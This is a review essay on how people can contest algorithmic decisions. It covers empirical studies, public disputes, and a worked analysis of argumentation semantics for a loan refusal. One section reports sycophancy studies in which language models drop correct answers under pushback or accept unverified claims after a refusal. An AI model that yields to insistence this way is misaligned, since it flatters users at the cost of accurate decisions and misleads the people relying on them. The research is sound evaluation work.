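Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people to read about Kim, whose loan application a bank had rejected. The researchers varied whether the loan was for a home or a holiday, whether the bank explained its decision, whether a human oversaw the software, and whether Kim could contest the result. Participants rated the procedure as fairer when Kim could contest the result, but human oversight of the original decision made no detectable difference to their ratings.

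However, the participants doubted that contesting would do Kim much good. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice in the process at −1.84 when there was no way to contest, and at −0.81 and −0.65 in the two versions with one. Their ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome rose from −1.69 to −1.21 and −1.30. The team had not planned this analysis in advance, so these figures deserve less weight than the main result.

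In an earlier, more discouraging experiment on content moderation, Vaccaro and colleagues compared several forms of appeal with no appeal, and none of the forms made the decision seem fairer. Participants' appeals went well beyond the decision itself. Some objected to the platform's goals in moderating content, and some to any use of automation.

It isn't obvious why the two experiments disagree. Kim's readers typically finished in under eight minutes and judged a stranger's situation without writing an appeal themselves. Perhaps people think better of a right to appeal before they have tried to use it. Neither experiment measured whether appeals corrected wrong decisions, and people could easily rate a procedure as fair even if it corrected very few.

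### What people would ask for

*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had experience of letting their homes to tourists. The scenario came from Amsterdam, which had planned to use a machine learning model to estimate whether a reported property was an illegal holiday rental. The city had not deployed the model because of delays in collecting data. Each participant received a mock letter from their own city. It accused them of letting their home illegally, warned of a penalty of up to 21,750 euros, mentioned that the city used AI, and gave them six weeks to object by telephone.

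They then saw an information sheet about the system, which listed the factors behind the result with a number for each. The street code had contributed +3.87, and whether the reporter was anonymous had contributed +2.5. All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, but they could not learn this from the list. One wanted to know what he or she had done wrong and added, "Don't give me these numbers." The objection was reasonable, because a street code might help a model predict illegal lets but is hardly evidence that a particular person has let a home illegally. An applicant who saw only the 0.8 beside "employment was not continuous" might react in the same way, although the argument at least states a reason that she can dispute.

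How much else people wanted to know depended on what they thought had gone wrong and how much they knew about AI. Someone who had let the property with a licence could produce the licence. Someone who had never let it had to prove that something hadn't happened, and this was the only situation in which participants began to question the system itself. People who knew little about AI mostly didn't want to learn how the model worked, because they couldn't see how they would use the information. Those with experience of AI fairness wanted to question the weights, the choice of data and how developers had built the model. A single explanation for everyone would therefore probably overwhelm some people and leave others with too little to argue with. One participant suggested a diagram of the individual case, with the details at the end for anyone who wanted them.

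Participants generally preferred a human reviewer, and many wanted one who understood AI. Many also asked for an independent third party to make up for the city's advantage in knowledge and power. They resented having to correct the software's mistakes at all, and a few thought the city should compensate people it wrongly flagged.

The participants were well educated and were responding to an imaginary letter, and some admitted that they would not have read the information sheet if the interview had not required it. People in a real dispute might want even less technical detail. The need for a concrete reason and for someone to talk to seems more likely to carry over to real disputes, because participants shared it regardless of their technical knowledge.

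### Help from others

The wish for a third party fits research on people with less education, time or money. Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, studied how people follow up and dispute decisions about land ownership in rural India and affordable housing in American cities. Intermediaries such as lawyers and charity staff did much of the work. A companion piece, *Contestability on the Margins*, proposes that a system ask applicants whether they want someone to contact them, because a phone number at the bottom of a letter leaves the first step to them. It also suggests requesting more information when a case is close to the threshold, which could prevent some wrong refusals and the appeals that follow.

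If intermediaries do much of the contesting, designers should probably build for them as well. *Humans in the Contestability Loop* (2026) describes an interface that helps social counsellors understand and contest the results of a welfare fraud detection system. The designers developed it with counsellors, first working out what information the counsellors needed and then testing prototypes. An editable argument graph might be more realistic for a counsellor who sees similar cases every week than for a client who has to learn it during a crisis.

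Intermediaries can also notice patterns. Someone flagged by the Amsterdam system would have little reason to suspect a general fault, but fifty such people might suspect one if they compared their letters. Participants in the holiday rental study wanted individual answers in their own cases, but they believed that a challenge to the system itself would work better if people brought it together, with help from experts and the press.

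Australia's "robo-debt" scheme, which Lyons and colleagues discuss, illustrates how little individual appeals can achieve on their own. For about four years the government matched welfare payments against tax returns and automatically sent people demands for supposed debts. It pressed recipients to prove that they owed nothing, although the law required the government to prove that they did. Some people went to a tribunal and had their debts overturned, in some cases because of faults in the scheme as a whole, but the government kept using it. It conceded that the scheme was unlawful and agreed to refund the money only after lawyers launched a class action.

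The tribunal allowed local contestation, but achieving global contestation took a class action. An appeals procedure can also help keep a bad system in place. Lyons and colleagues cite the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, which found governments using the existence of appeals as an argument against oversight and reform.

A group also needs evidence that no member could easily collect alone. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, cite a proposal by Upadhyay and colleagues for coordinated freedom of information requests that would build a record for later challenges. Diakopoulos quotes the same team's view that successful contestation "can be deeply relational", meaning that people rely on their allies to work out which information will persuade, how to get it and what risks to take.

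### How organisations resist

Most of the design proposals assume that the organisation wants to hear objections. Pi and colleagues examined 43 real disputes in which people made demands of an organisation that built, used or governed an AI system. They found the cases through a public database of AI incidents, earlier academic collections and the news. The challengers included individuals, public interest groups, unions, professional bodies and sometimes regulators. Many disputes began with one harmful result and then widened to the system's design or how the organisation introduced it.

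The organisations resisted in six ways, and one case in Arkansas illustrates four. The state used an algorithm to set how many hours of home care people received under Medicaid, the American public health programme for people on low incomes. Officials justified the algorithm as more objective than human assessors. They played down the harm by pointing out that some people had gained hours, although nearly half had lost a substantial number. They tried to restrict the challenge by arguing that people had to exhaust the state's own procedures before going to court. They also made limited concessions, including back payments to individuals, while resisting an audit of the algorithm. Lawsuits and public anger eventually led the state to abandon it.

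The other two responses were to deny responsibility and to keep information secret. Air Canada told a customer whom its chatbot had misled that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued that discrimination law did not apply to it because employers made the hiring decisions, but the court rejected this. In Idaho, the state claimed that the formula it used to set Medicaid budgets was a trade secret. The people whose budgets it had cut then stopped trying to show that the formula was wrong and argued instead that they had never had a fair chance to contest the cuts. With this argument, they won an order in 2017 to replace the formula. The state had still not fully implemented the replacement in 2026, fourteen years into the dispute.

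Some organisations gave way quickly. In 2020 the British government withdrew an algorithm that had set school leavers' exam grades and used teachers' assessments instead. Pi and colleagues found that such cases tended to combine an obvious harm, a clearly responsible institution and a cheap alternative. The outcome of a dispute therefore depended only partly on whether people had good grounds for objecting. São Paulo's metro faced an organised campaign against its facial recognition system, but the authorities had already invested in it and argued that abandoning it would cost more than keeping it.

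The 43 cases can't show how common each response is because they come from public sources, which tend to report conflict. A bank that quietly corrects an applicant's income after one phone call, for example, will never appear in an incident database. But the concessions in Arkansas suggest that a bank might contain challenges to an argument graph by letting each applicant correct her own case while refusing to discuss the rule that produced the errors.

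### Four needs to add to the legal ones

The research adds four needs to the six legal requirements, and the numbering continues from that list.

7. A usable channel. People need instructions, plain language and a person who can discuss the case. This costs money: the software company Adobe warned the Australian government that mandatory internal reviews could burden small businesses, and Yurrita and colleagues acknowledge that public agencies may lack the staff for the conversations their participants wanted.
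8. Help from others. An adviser should understand both the law and the technology and be independent of the organisation that made the decision. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that public authorities could fund groups of decision subjects, provided the groups stay independent of them.
9. Access to the norms applied. The applicant needs the policy behind the 40% limit as well as her own ratio. Trade secrecy is a weaker excuse here, since a bank can usually state the purpose of a rule without publishing its model.
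10. A way to challenge the system as a whole. This means letting groups bring a challenge and giving someone the power to change the shared rule. One Australian regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, would go further and let people contest an algorithm that might affect them in future. Someone would then have to keep checking that the organisation makes the change, as the Idaho case shows.

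## Why use argumentation for this?

A bank could let people contest its decisions without an argument graph. It could tell a loan applicant which changes to her application would have got her the loan, let her argue with a chatbot, or ask a loan officer to read a letter from her. Anyone who proposes a graph has to explain what it would add to these simpler options.

Leofante and colleagues make the fullest case for argumentation. They set out what any contestable system needs, then argue that computational argumentation can provide all of it.

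### What a contestable system needs

The system needs a model, which turns an application into a decision, and an explanation method, which shows how the model reached that decision. It also needs a redress method, which changes the decision or the model when a challenge succeeds. Without one, the bank can explain to the applicant why it refused her loan, but she has no way to get the refusal changed. The challenger, who may be a person or another automated system, needs a way to find grounds for a challenge. The two sides also need a channel for exchanging explanations and grounds, either in ordinary language or in a structured format.

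A challenge can have any of three targets:

1. The output. The applicant objects to the refusal itself. Strictly speaking, she needs no explanation for this, though one would help her choose her evidence.
2. The reasoning in her case. She objects to a step, such as the one from "she took a break" to "she was not continuously employed". To do this she needs an explanation that reveals the steps.
3. The whole model. Someone objects to a rule as it applies to everybody. A regulator could do this without having any particular applicant in mind, but would need an explanation of the entire model.

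Leofante and colleagues leave out challenges to the input data, which they call trivial because the bank can correct a wrong entry without altering its model. But for an applicant whose file shows a gap in employment that never happened, the wrong entry may be the whole dispute.

### What argumentation is supposed to supply

For explanation, researchers have already translated neural networks and other models into argument graphs. They can extract from a graph a "dispute tree", which lays out the moves and countermoves behind a conclusion, or a score for each argument's influence. For redress, many papers study how to revise sets of arguments, including how to remove an argument cleanly and how to make a chosen argument acceptable. For interaction, researchers have defined formal dialogues in which two parties persuade each other or pool what they know. In one scheme from 2023, each party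 has its own argument graph and they exchange arguments to resolve a disagreement. If one party is challenging a decision, her graph also supplies the grounds for her challenge.

Argumentation can express the explanation, the objection and the outcome in one format. The applicant could read the bank's reasons, object to one and see the result without anyone translating between an explanation tool and a separate appeals system.

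However, the evidence for this comes from separate results, many of them unrelated to contesting decisions. Leofante and colleagues acknowledge that combining them into a complete system would take considerable engineering, including software that can handle very large graphs. Researchers have since built several systems.

The paper also calls argumentation "uniquely suited" to the task, which goes too far. FIND, one of the paper's own examples of contesting a whole model, is a tool that lets people correct a text classifier without an argument graph. It shows them a word cloud for each feature the classifier has learned. They switch off the features that look irrelevant, and the tool retrains the classifier without them.

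The loan example isn't ideal either, because the lender has three readable rules, and a manager could add "except for training" to the first. A graph becomes more useful when reasons have to be weighed. If the employer's letter only partly answers the lender's worry about the break, the graph can represent the letter as an attack of moderate strength, and a program can calculate whether that is enough.

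However, someone has to write those arguments and choose their strengths. Freiesleben and colleagues make a similar objection to Algocate, an earlier tool by Henin and Le Métayer that produces evidence for and against a decision. They consider Algocate hard to use because it needs a complete logical specification of the norms behind the decision and a ranking of the arguments by strength.

### Counterfactuals and feature attributions

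The best-known alternatives come from explainable AI. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the application that would have reversed the decision. A feature attribution scores how far each fact in the application pushed the decision one way or the other. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such explanations help people contest decisions much less than many researchers have assumed.

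They start with two ways a refusal can be wrong. It is *normatively* wrong if the applicant would have repaid the loan. The bank can't observe that in advance, so it estimates the probability of repayment from her features x and lends if the estimate exceeds a threshold τ. The refusal is *epistemically* wrong if the true probability p(x), given her true features, exceeds τ, but the bank refused her because its model or data was inaccurate. Either error would be a reason to reverse the decision by the bank's own standards.

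The researchers then trained a decision tree on a standard set of 1,000 German credit records. It refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344, but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME, a popular attribution method that fits a simple linear model around a single case, also found that asking for more money improved this applicant's chances. This seems absurd, and the applicant appears to have excellent grounds for contesting the refusal.

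The case is weak. If two nearly identical applications deserve the same decision and get different ones, one of the decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval. Suppose applicants differ in one feature x between 0 and 1, the true probability of repayment equals x, and τ is 0.5. The bank's faulty model estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5, and as 2 − 2x otherwise. An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused. She learns from a counterfactual explanation that at 0.26 she would have got an estimate of 0.52 and been approved. But the true probabilities are 0.2 and 0.26, so the bank should refuse in both cases, and the model is wrong only at 0.26.

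Feature attributions prove even less. If LIME fits the model closely and gives a feature a weight in the wrong direction, this shows only that some of the model's probabilities nearby are inaccurate. In the same example, the model's estimates around x = 0.6 fall when they should rise, yet every decision within 0.1 of that point is right. The paper also covers anchors, sets of conditions that almost guarantee a decision, and they prove no more than counterfactuals do.

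The credit example makes the argument look a little stronger than it is. The tree classified 68% of the test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct in 70% of them, and the researchers chose the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual. A competent bank's model would probably behave less strangely. But the theorems don't depend on the example. A nearby error might still justify a review, in Huang and Grote's sense, even though it can't justify a reversal.

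Freiesleben and colleagues would instead give the applicant what she needs to argue each of their three grounds for contesting a refusal. To argue that the data are wrong, she should be able to see what the bank holds on her and run the model on corrected values. If the correction changes the result, the bank can uphold its refusal only by doubting its own model.

She should also learn whether equally good models disagree about her. Suppose the bank trains 100 models by the same process and 30 of them approve her. Then at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, whichever answer is right. But this minimum is the size of the smaller group, so it can never exceed half the models. Disagreement between models is a good reason to review a case, but it can't show on its own that the refusal was probably wrong.

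Finally, she should be able to submit facts that the model never considered, such as her employer's letter. The researchers prove that a decision maker who uses extra facts optimally will make no more mistakes on average than one who ignores them. But the bank has no model that includes employers' letters, so it can't calculate how this one affects her chances of repaying. The researchers expect the two sides to negotiate.

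An argument graph is most useful here because the applicant could add the letter as an attack on "employment was not continuous", and the system could recalculate without new training data. But somebody would have to score the letter, and nothing in the calculation ties that score to the probability that she will repay. The general objection to explanations also applies to the graph. Seeing the bank's reasoning doesn't prove it wrong, so she still needs evidence from outside the system.

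Explanations can also fail at recourse, the job that suits them best. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) asked 20 language models to explain refusals under seven sets of rules. In one case, a family applying for American public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, either of which disqualified them. A model correctly told them that their assets were too high, but if they had reduced their assets and reapplied, the home would still have disqualified them. Under six of the seven sets of rules, when several independent reasons applied, citing one was almost never enough. The frontier models cited enough to make a successful application possible in 92% to 99% of cases with multiple reasons, but the weakest model did so in only 23%.

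Contestation has the same problem, since an applicant who defeats one objection may find that another is still enough to reject her application. A complete argument graph would at least show her all the objections at the start.

### Telling a language model that it is wrong

If a language model made the decision, the easiest way to contest it is to tell the model that the decision is wrong. This would work well if models corrected their mistakes and kept their right answers. Researchers who study sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, have measured how often models do each.

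In SycEval, an early test, Fanous and colleagues challenged models' answers to mathematical and medical questions with increasingly forceful rebuttals. According to *PARROT* (2025), answers switched between right and wrong in about 58% of cases, more often from wrong to right. *FIGS* (2026) objects that SycEval counts every such switch as sycophancy, even when the model corrects itself after a valid challenge. Evaluating contestation requires counting these corrections separately from switches to wrong answers.

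*Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) did this for five models on school-style maths problems. When a user questioned GPT-4o's answers to solvable problems, it kept nearly all its right answers but also about 72% of its wrong ones. A version of DeepSeek's R1 corrected between 62% and 70% of its wrong answers to such problems, but it abandoned 43% of its right ones when the user merely asked "Are you sure?" These models are no longer the newest, but the comparison shows how much the outcome of a challenge could depend on which model the bank had bought.

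How a model responds to a challenge can also depend on how long its reply can be. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) told small open models that their answers to multiple-choice questions seemed wrong, without giving a reason. Qwen3-4B corrected 12% of its wrong answers when its reply was limited to 96 tokens (word fragments), and 43% when the limit was 1,024. The share of right answers it abandoned also rose, from 8% to 14%.

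Lee's formula for the overall effect is simple. If a is the model's accuracy before the challenge, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, then accuracy changes by

(1 − a) × c − a × k

which is positive only if a is below c / (c + k). With the longer replies, that break-even point was 76% for Qwen3-4B. Its initial accuracy was 66%, so the challenges helped, by 5.7 percentage points. If it had started at 80% with the same rates of changing its mind, they would have cost it about two points. Inviting everyone to say "that's wrong" could therefore make a fairly accurate decision system worse.

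More detailed challenges can help a model correct its errors, but bad reasons can also persuade it to accept a wrong answer. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), user feedback raised the share of planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash repaired from 82% to 91%. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by 34% on average when it came with another model's mistaken solution, compared with 11% and 7% for two simpler versions.

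Persistent pushback can also change a model's answer when it shouldn't. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models change more answers when pushback is repeated over many turns. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), the accuracy of one model, Nemotron, fell by 33 percentage points when a user insisted on a wrong answer, even though the model had all the evidence it needed.

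In the experiment closest to a loan appeal, *The Follow-Up Effect*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models decide requests such as refunds and insurance claims under written criteria. The results are more encouraging in one respect, as arguments and emotional appeals without new facts barely moved the models. But unverified facts that a customer sent after a refusal often changed their decisions, although one frontier model approved none of these requests.

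An argument graph would remove some of this unpredictability. An edit has the same effect however often or insistently the applicant asks for it, and anyone can see which edit changed the verdict. But the result is only as good as the base scores, and if a language model sets them, the applicant's persuasiveness may matter again.

### Asking a person

The more serious alternative to argumentation is an ordinary appeal to a human, which most participants in the Amsterdam holiday rental study preferred. A human reviewer can consider evidence that nobody planned for. Freiesleben and colleagues describe a student accused of cheating who shows her professor handwritten notes and the version history of her essay. The professor can see why these matter without a formal model. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) adds that people can generally ask a human decision maker for reasons, and that in high-stakes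 decisions officials often have to record those reasons when they decide.

Human channels for contesting decisions have well-known faults. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), a study of American public defenders, cites research showing that people who sued over harm from algorithms sometimes lacked documents and recognised expertise, and had difficulty persuading courts to hear them. Disputes can also take years. In the cases that Pi and colleagues collected, the dispute over the Dutch childcare benefits scandal lasted eight years, and one over an algorithm that allocates cash assistance in Jordan was still going after more than seven. However, those were campaigns against entire systems, so we can infer little from them about how long a loan officer takes to consider one applicant's letter.

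Leofante and colleagues don't compare their approach with human review, but a graph might be most useful as an aid to human reviewers. The loan officer would decide whether to believe the employer's letter, and the graph would record what she accepted and apply it consistently to the rest of the decision. The 2024 paper's case for argumentation doesn't establish whether this would produce better decisions than a loan officer taking notes, which would have to be tested.

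### Related proposals

Researchers outside the Imperial group also use argumentation, but differently. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues argued in *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) that examining a contested decision requires its own methods, and proposed combining software engineering with rule-based techniques. Several of them later worked with Dignum, Michael and colleagues on *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (2025), which treats contestation as a formal dialogue between the person affected and a representative of the institution.

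The representative begins by asserting the decision, for example that the bank should reject an application for a youth loan. The applicant can assert the opposite, which works like asking "why?" and forces the representative to give a reason, such as that the applicant is over 18. She might reply that the scheme makes an exception for unemployed people under 25. Either side can dispute the other's premises, until the argument reaches evidence such as an identity card. The appeal succeeds if the representative runs out of sufficiently strong replies, and fails if the applicant does.

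Dignum and colleagues list seven kinds of grounds for contesting a decision, including factual errors, appeals to values, and complaints that the institution approved someone in the same position. Unlike Leofante and colleagues, they explicitly include challenges to the input data. Their dialogue also works when nobody can see inside the model, because the institution has to justify the decision against its own policies and the law. It therefore addresses the difference between explanation and justification more directly than a graph of the model's reasoning does.

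The drawback is that the institution must define in advance which kinds of argument and evidence it will accept. Bare assertions rank lowest and evidence highest, but how the rest rank depends on the context, and the two sides may dispute that too. A prototype arbitrator exists, but the paper reports no trial with people.

Another proposal, evaluative AI (Miller, 2023), gives a decision maker several hypotheses with the evidence for and against each, instead of a single recommendation. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) suggests ranking the hypotheses with a weighted argument graph. In its simplified medical example, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, and diagnoses support or attack treatments. Antivirals and antibiotics tie at 0.40, ahead of a bronchodilator at 0.31. A doctor who disagrees can change a weight or add evidence.

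They propose seven principles for such rankings. Several existing semantics satisfy the four basic ones, which include the principle that adding evidence for a hypothesis should never lower its rank. It is unclear whether any of them satisfies robustness, which requires that small changes in the evidence or weights don't cause large reversals. Robustness could also conflict with contestability, another of the seven, because someone who is narrowly refused a loan wants a small, justified correction to reverse the result.

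There is little sign yet that showing people evidence instead of a recommendation makes them more accurate. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) assigned 290 people to judge whether a text contained a theme, with either no AI help, one of three kinds of AI recommendation, or evidence without a recommendation. As the title indicates, the groups differed in bias, not performance.

*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) extends this case to systems that use language models. As in the claim-checking system of Freedman and colleagues, a language model would write the arguments and a separate program would compute the verdict, but each argument would also link to its source text. If the program recommends a drug because it treats the patient's condition, a physician can add that this patient has a contraindication, and the program recalculates. Two of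 the paper's four authors, Rago and Toni, also co-wrote the 2024 paper, so it is not independent support for the case.

Vasileiou and colleagues point out that existing prototypes work only in constrained settings and that current benchmarks measure isolated tasks, such as extracting arguments from text. They want to know four things that nobody has tested: whether inspecting and correcting a graph takes longer than doing the work unaided, how much mental effort it takes, whether people can find the mistakes in a graph, and whether the resulting decisions contain fewer errors.

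## How does each kind of challenge change the verdict?

The bank refused the loan because "grant the loan" finished with a strength of 0.4 and needed more than 0.5. The applicant can try to raise the strength by adding an argument, persuading the bank to drop an attack, disputing a base score, or disputing how much an attack should count.

As before, "employment was not continuous" attacks the loan with strength 0.8, and "income covers the repayments" supports it with strength 0.6. DF-QuAD computes the verdict as 0.5 + 0.5 × (support − attack).

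### Editing the loan graph

Suppose she submits her employer's letter. The bank adds the argument "the break was training the employer asked for" as an attack on "employment was not continuous", with a base score of 0.5. This takes away half the strength of the bank's objection:

0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The support is now larger than the attack, and the topic argument rises to

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.6

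so she gets the loan. But a sceptical loan officer might give the letter only 0.2. The objection then keeps most of its strength:

0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.64

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.64) = 0.48

The verdict has moved in her favour, but she is still refused. The letter's break-even score, b, would bring the objection down to 0.6, so 0.8 × (1 − b) = 0.6 and b = 0.25. She loses if the two sides tie, so the letter has to score above 0.25. Most of her dispute with the bank is therefore about who sets this score, and on what grounds.

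The letter's place in the graph also matters. If the bank entered it as a direct supporter of the loan, again at 0.5, the combined support would be 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. That only equals the attack, so she would lose. As a direct supporter, the letter would need more than 0.5, twice what it needs as an attack on the objection. An applicant without an adviser is unlikely to know this.

She could instead persuade the bank that career breaks are no reason to refuse a loan. The bank would remove the attack, leaving only the support:

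0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8

Or she could accept that breaks matter and dispute the 0.8. If the bank lowers it to 0.5, the verdict becomes

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.55

and any score below 0.6 would have been enough.

Finally, she can dispute the objection's relevance by putting an edge weight w on the attack. Under the edge-weighted formulas in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026), the attack then counts for 0.8 × w, which is less than 0.6 if w is below 0.75. A weight of 0.5 would bring the verdict to 0.6.

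The verdict is 0.55 whether the bank lowers the objection's base score to 0.5, puts a weight of 0.625 on the attack, or accepts the letter at 0.375. Accepting the letter helps only this applicant, whereas a lower weight might reasonably apply to everyone who has taken a break. The bank therefore needs to record which change it made and why, because nobody could work that out from the new verdict.

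### What the guarantees cover

Freedman and colleagues define two properties that a gradual semantics should have if people are going to contest its results.

The first is base score contestability. Raise the base score of one argument and leave everything else alone. If the argument is pro, the strength of the topic argument must not fall. If it is con, the strength must not rise. Writing σ(α*) for the topic argument's strength before the change and σ′(α*) for its strength afterwards, the requirement is

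σ(α*) ≤ σ′(α*) for a pro argument

σ(α*) ≥ σ′(α*) for a con argument

The second, argument relation contestability, requires the same when someone adds an argument that attacks or supports one existing argument. The employer's letter is pro because its path to the loan contains two attacks. The formal definition covers only additions, but removing an argument is the same comparison in reverse, so deleting a con argument can't hurt the applicant either.

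DF-QuAD has both properties. The proof works by tracing a change in base score along its path to the topic argument. Raising an argument's base score can't lower its own strength. If that argument supports the next one, the next one can't get weaker, and if it attacks the next one, the next one can't get stronger. Each attack on the path therefore reverses the direction of the change and each support preserves it, so any change in the topic argument's strength is in the original direction if the number of attacks is even and in the opposite direction if it is odd.

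Adding the letter at 0.5 has the same effect as raising its score from 0 to 0.5 if it had already been in the graph. This is because DF-QuAD multiplies by each argument's shortfall from 1, and an argument with strength 0 has a shortfall of 1, so it doesn't change the result.

An applicant who adds a pro argument to her graph can't make her position worse. This is an advantage over arguing with a language model, which may abandon a right answer when someone questions it. But both properties use "≤" and "≥", so they allow the verdict to stay the same. A semantics that ignored every argument and always returned the base score of "grant the loan" would satisfy both. *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)* (Potyka, 2018) mentions such a rule as the extreme case of a semantics that changes base scores very little.

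Nobody would build a lending system on that rule, but the published Euler-based semantics has a milder version of the problem. Potyka shows that under this semantics an argument's strength can't fall below the square of its base score. "Employment was not continuous" starts at 0.8, so it can't fall below 0.64, however many letters the applicant produces. The semantics adds up the strengths on each side, and 0.64 is more than the 0.6 in her favour, so each letter would move the verdict towards approval but no number of letters could get her the loan.

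### When a sound objection changes nothing

DF-QuAD has a different way of getting stuck. Suppose the bank has a second objection, "she has an unpaid court judgment", with a strength of 1. The combined attack is

1 − (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 1) = 1

and the verdict is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 1) = 0.3. Now suppose she convinces the bank to withdraw its objection about the career break. The combined attack is still 1 and the verdict is still 0.3. The attack is saturated: one attacker at full strength has used up all the room, so nothing that happens to the other attackers makes any difference.

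This can be defended, because the career break doesn't matter if the court judgment justifies a refusal by itself. But the bank should still make the correction, because the judgment may turn out to be against someone else with the same name. Removing the judgment would then bring the verdict to 0.8 if the bank had already dropped the objection about the career break, but only to 0.4 if it hadn't.

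An attacker at full strength also works as a veto. With a neutral base score of 0.5, a topic argument facing such an attacker can't rise above 0.5, no matter how many supporters it has. Potyka and Booth describe the general pattern in *Balancing Open-Mindedness and Conservativeness in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*. Under DF-QuAD, a single attacker at 0.5 prevents support from exceeding attack by more than 0.5, even with unlimited supporters at full strength. In the original loan graph, the attacker at 0.8 limits the verdict to 0.6. The applicant could narrowly win by adding enough supporters, but she would do better to attack the objection.

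Scores close to 1 have nearly the same effect. If the court judgment had a strength of 0.99, withdrawing the other objection would raise the verdict from 0.301 to 0.305. Several moderate objections can also come close to saturation together. Five at 0.6 each have a combined force of about 0.99, and defeating one of them raises the verdict only from 0.305 to 0.313. To get the loan, she would have to defeat four and weaken the fifth. A bank could therefore make its refusals hard to overturn just by listing many moderate objections.

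Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), who are outside the Imperial group, criticise DF-QuAD in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*. In one of their examples, an argument with a base score of 1 has a single attacker of strength 1, so its strength is 0. They then add a second attacker and one supporter, both also at 1, and the argument's strength rises to 1. The second attacker adds nothing because the attack is already at its maximum, while the supporter cancels the attack entirely. With every score at 0.99, the strength still rises from about 0.01 to 0.98. This seems a serious flaw in a system for settling disputes, since the two additions look evenly matched.

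They also list monotonicity among the properties that DF-QuAD fails. This appears to contradict the guarantees, but they presumably mean the strict version, under which a stronger attacker must always make a difference. The definition they print is the weak one, which allows strengths to stay the same, and Potyka and Booth prove that DF-QuAD satisfies it.

### Quadratic energy

The quadratic energy semantics avoids saturation by adding strengths instead of multiplying shortfalls. For an argument a, let E be the total strength of its supporters minus the total strength of its attackers. Then

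σ(a) = τ(a) − τ(a) × E² / (1 + E²), if E is negative or zero

σ(a) = τ(a) + (1 − τ(a)) × E² / (1 + E²), if E is positive

In the example with the court judgment at full strength, E is 0.6 − 1.8 = −1.2 and the verdict is about 0.20. Withdrawing the objection about the career break raises E to −0.4 and the verdict to 0.43. The bank still refuses the loan, but the applicant's successful challenge now raises the verdict.

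The two semantics treat her original challenges differently:

| Challenge | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.400, refused | 0.481, refused |
| Add the letter at 0.2 | 0.480, refused | 0.486, refused |
| Add the letter at 0.5 | 0.600, granted | 0.499, refused |
| Remove the attack | 0.800, granted | 0.632, granted |
| Lower the attacker's base score to 0.5 | 0.550, granted | 0.505, granted |
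| Put a weight of 0.5 on the attack | 0.600, granted | 0.519, granted |

With a score of 0.5, the letter gets her the loan under DF-QuAD but narrowly fails under quadratic energy. Squaring shrinks differences smaller than 1, so the letter removes only a fifth of the objection's strength under quadratic energy, compared with half under DF-QuAD. For her to get the loan, the letter would have to score more than about 0.58, compared with 0.25 under DF-QuAD. The bank would have settled which method applied when it chose its software, long before she wrote, and she probably couldn't tell which one it was from the bank's refusal letter.

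Freedman and colleagues say that if the topic argument's strength isn't 1, quadratic energy satisfies strict versions of both properties, which require the verdict to change. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) similarly says that both semantics are monotonic, but only quadratic energy is strictly monotonic.

That single condition is not enough. Suppose the bank is certain of its records and gives "employment was not continuous" a base score of 1, with a supporting argument, "her tax file shows a gap", at 0.8. The applicant attacks this objection with her letter at 0.5. The supporting argument outweighs the letter, so E is positive. A positive E can only raise the objection's strength, which is already at the maximum, so it is 1 with or without the letter. The verdict stays at 0.43, even though the topic argument's strength is well below 1.

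Potyka and Booth avoid this in their theorem on strict monotonicity by requiring base scores strictly between 0 and 1. For a challenge in a tree, it is enough that this holds for every argument on the path from the change to the verdict, including the topic argument. The score of any newly added argument and any edge weights on the path must also be above 0.

DF-QuAD also becomes strict if every base score lies strictly between 0 and 1, because then no attack or support can saturate. A bank could therefore get strict guarantees from either semantics by banning scores of exactly 0 and 1. But a strict guarantee is weak on its own, since a rise from 0.301 to 0.305 satisfies it. The size of the movement is the better reason to prefer quadratic energy. In the court judgment example, with the judgment at 0.99, withdrawing the other objection would raise the quadratic energy verdict from 0.21 to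 0.43.

Potyka and Booth point out that when a semantics adds up strengths, enough very weak arguments can overwhelm a strong one. In the loan graph, 21 new supporters with a strength of 0.01 each would change the verdict under quadratic energy, while DF-QuAD would take 69. A language model can write 69 weak arguments in seconds, so someone has to stop people from padding the graph.

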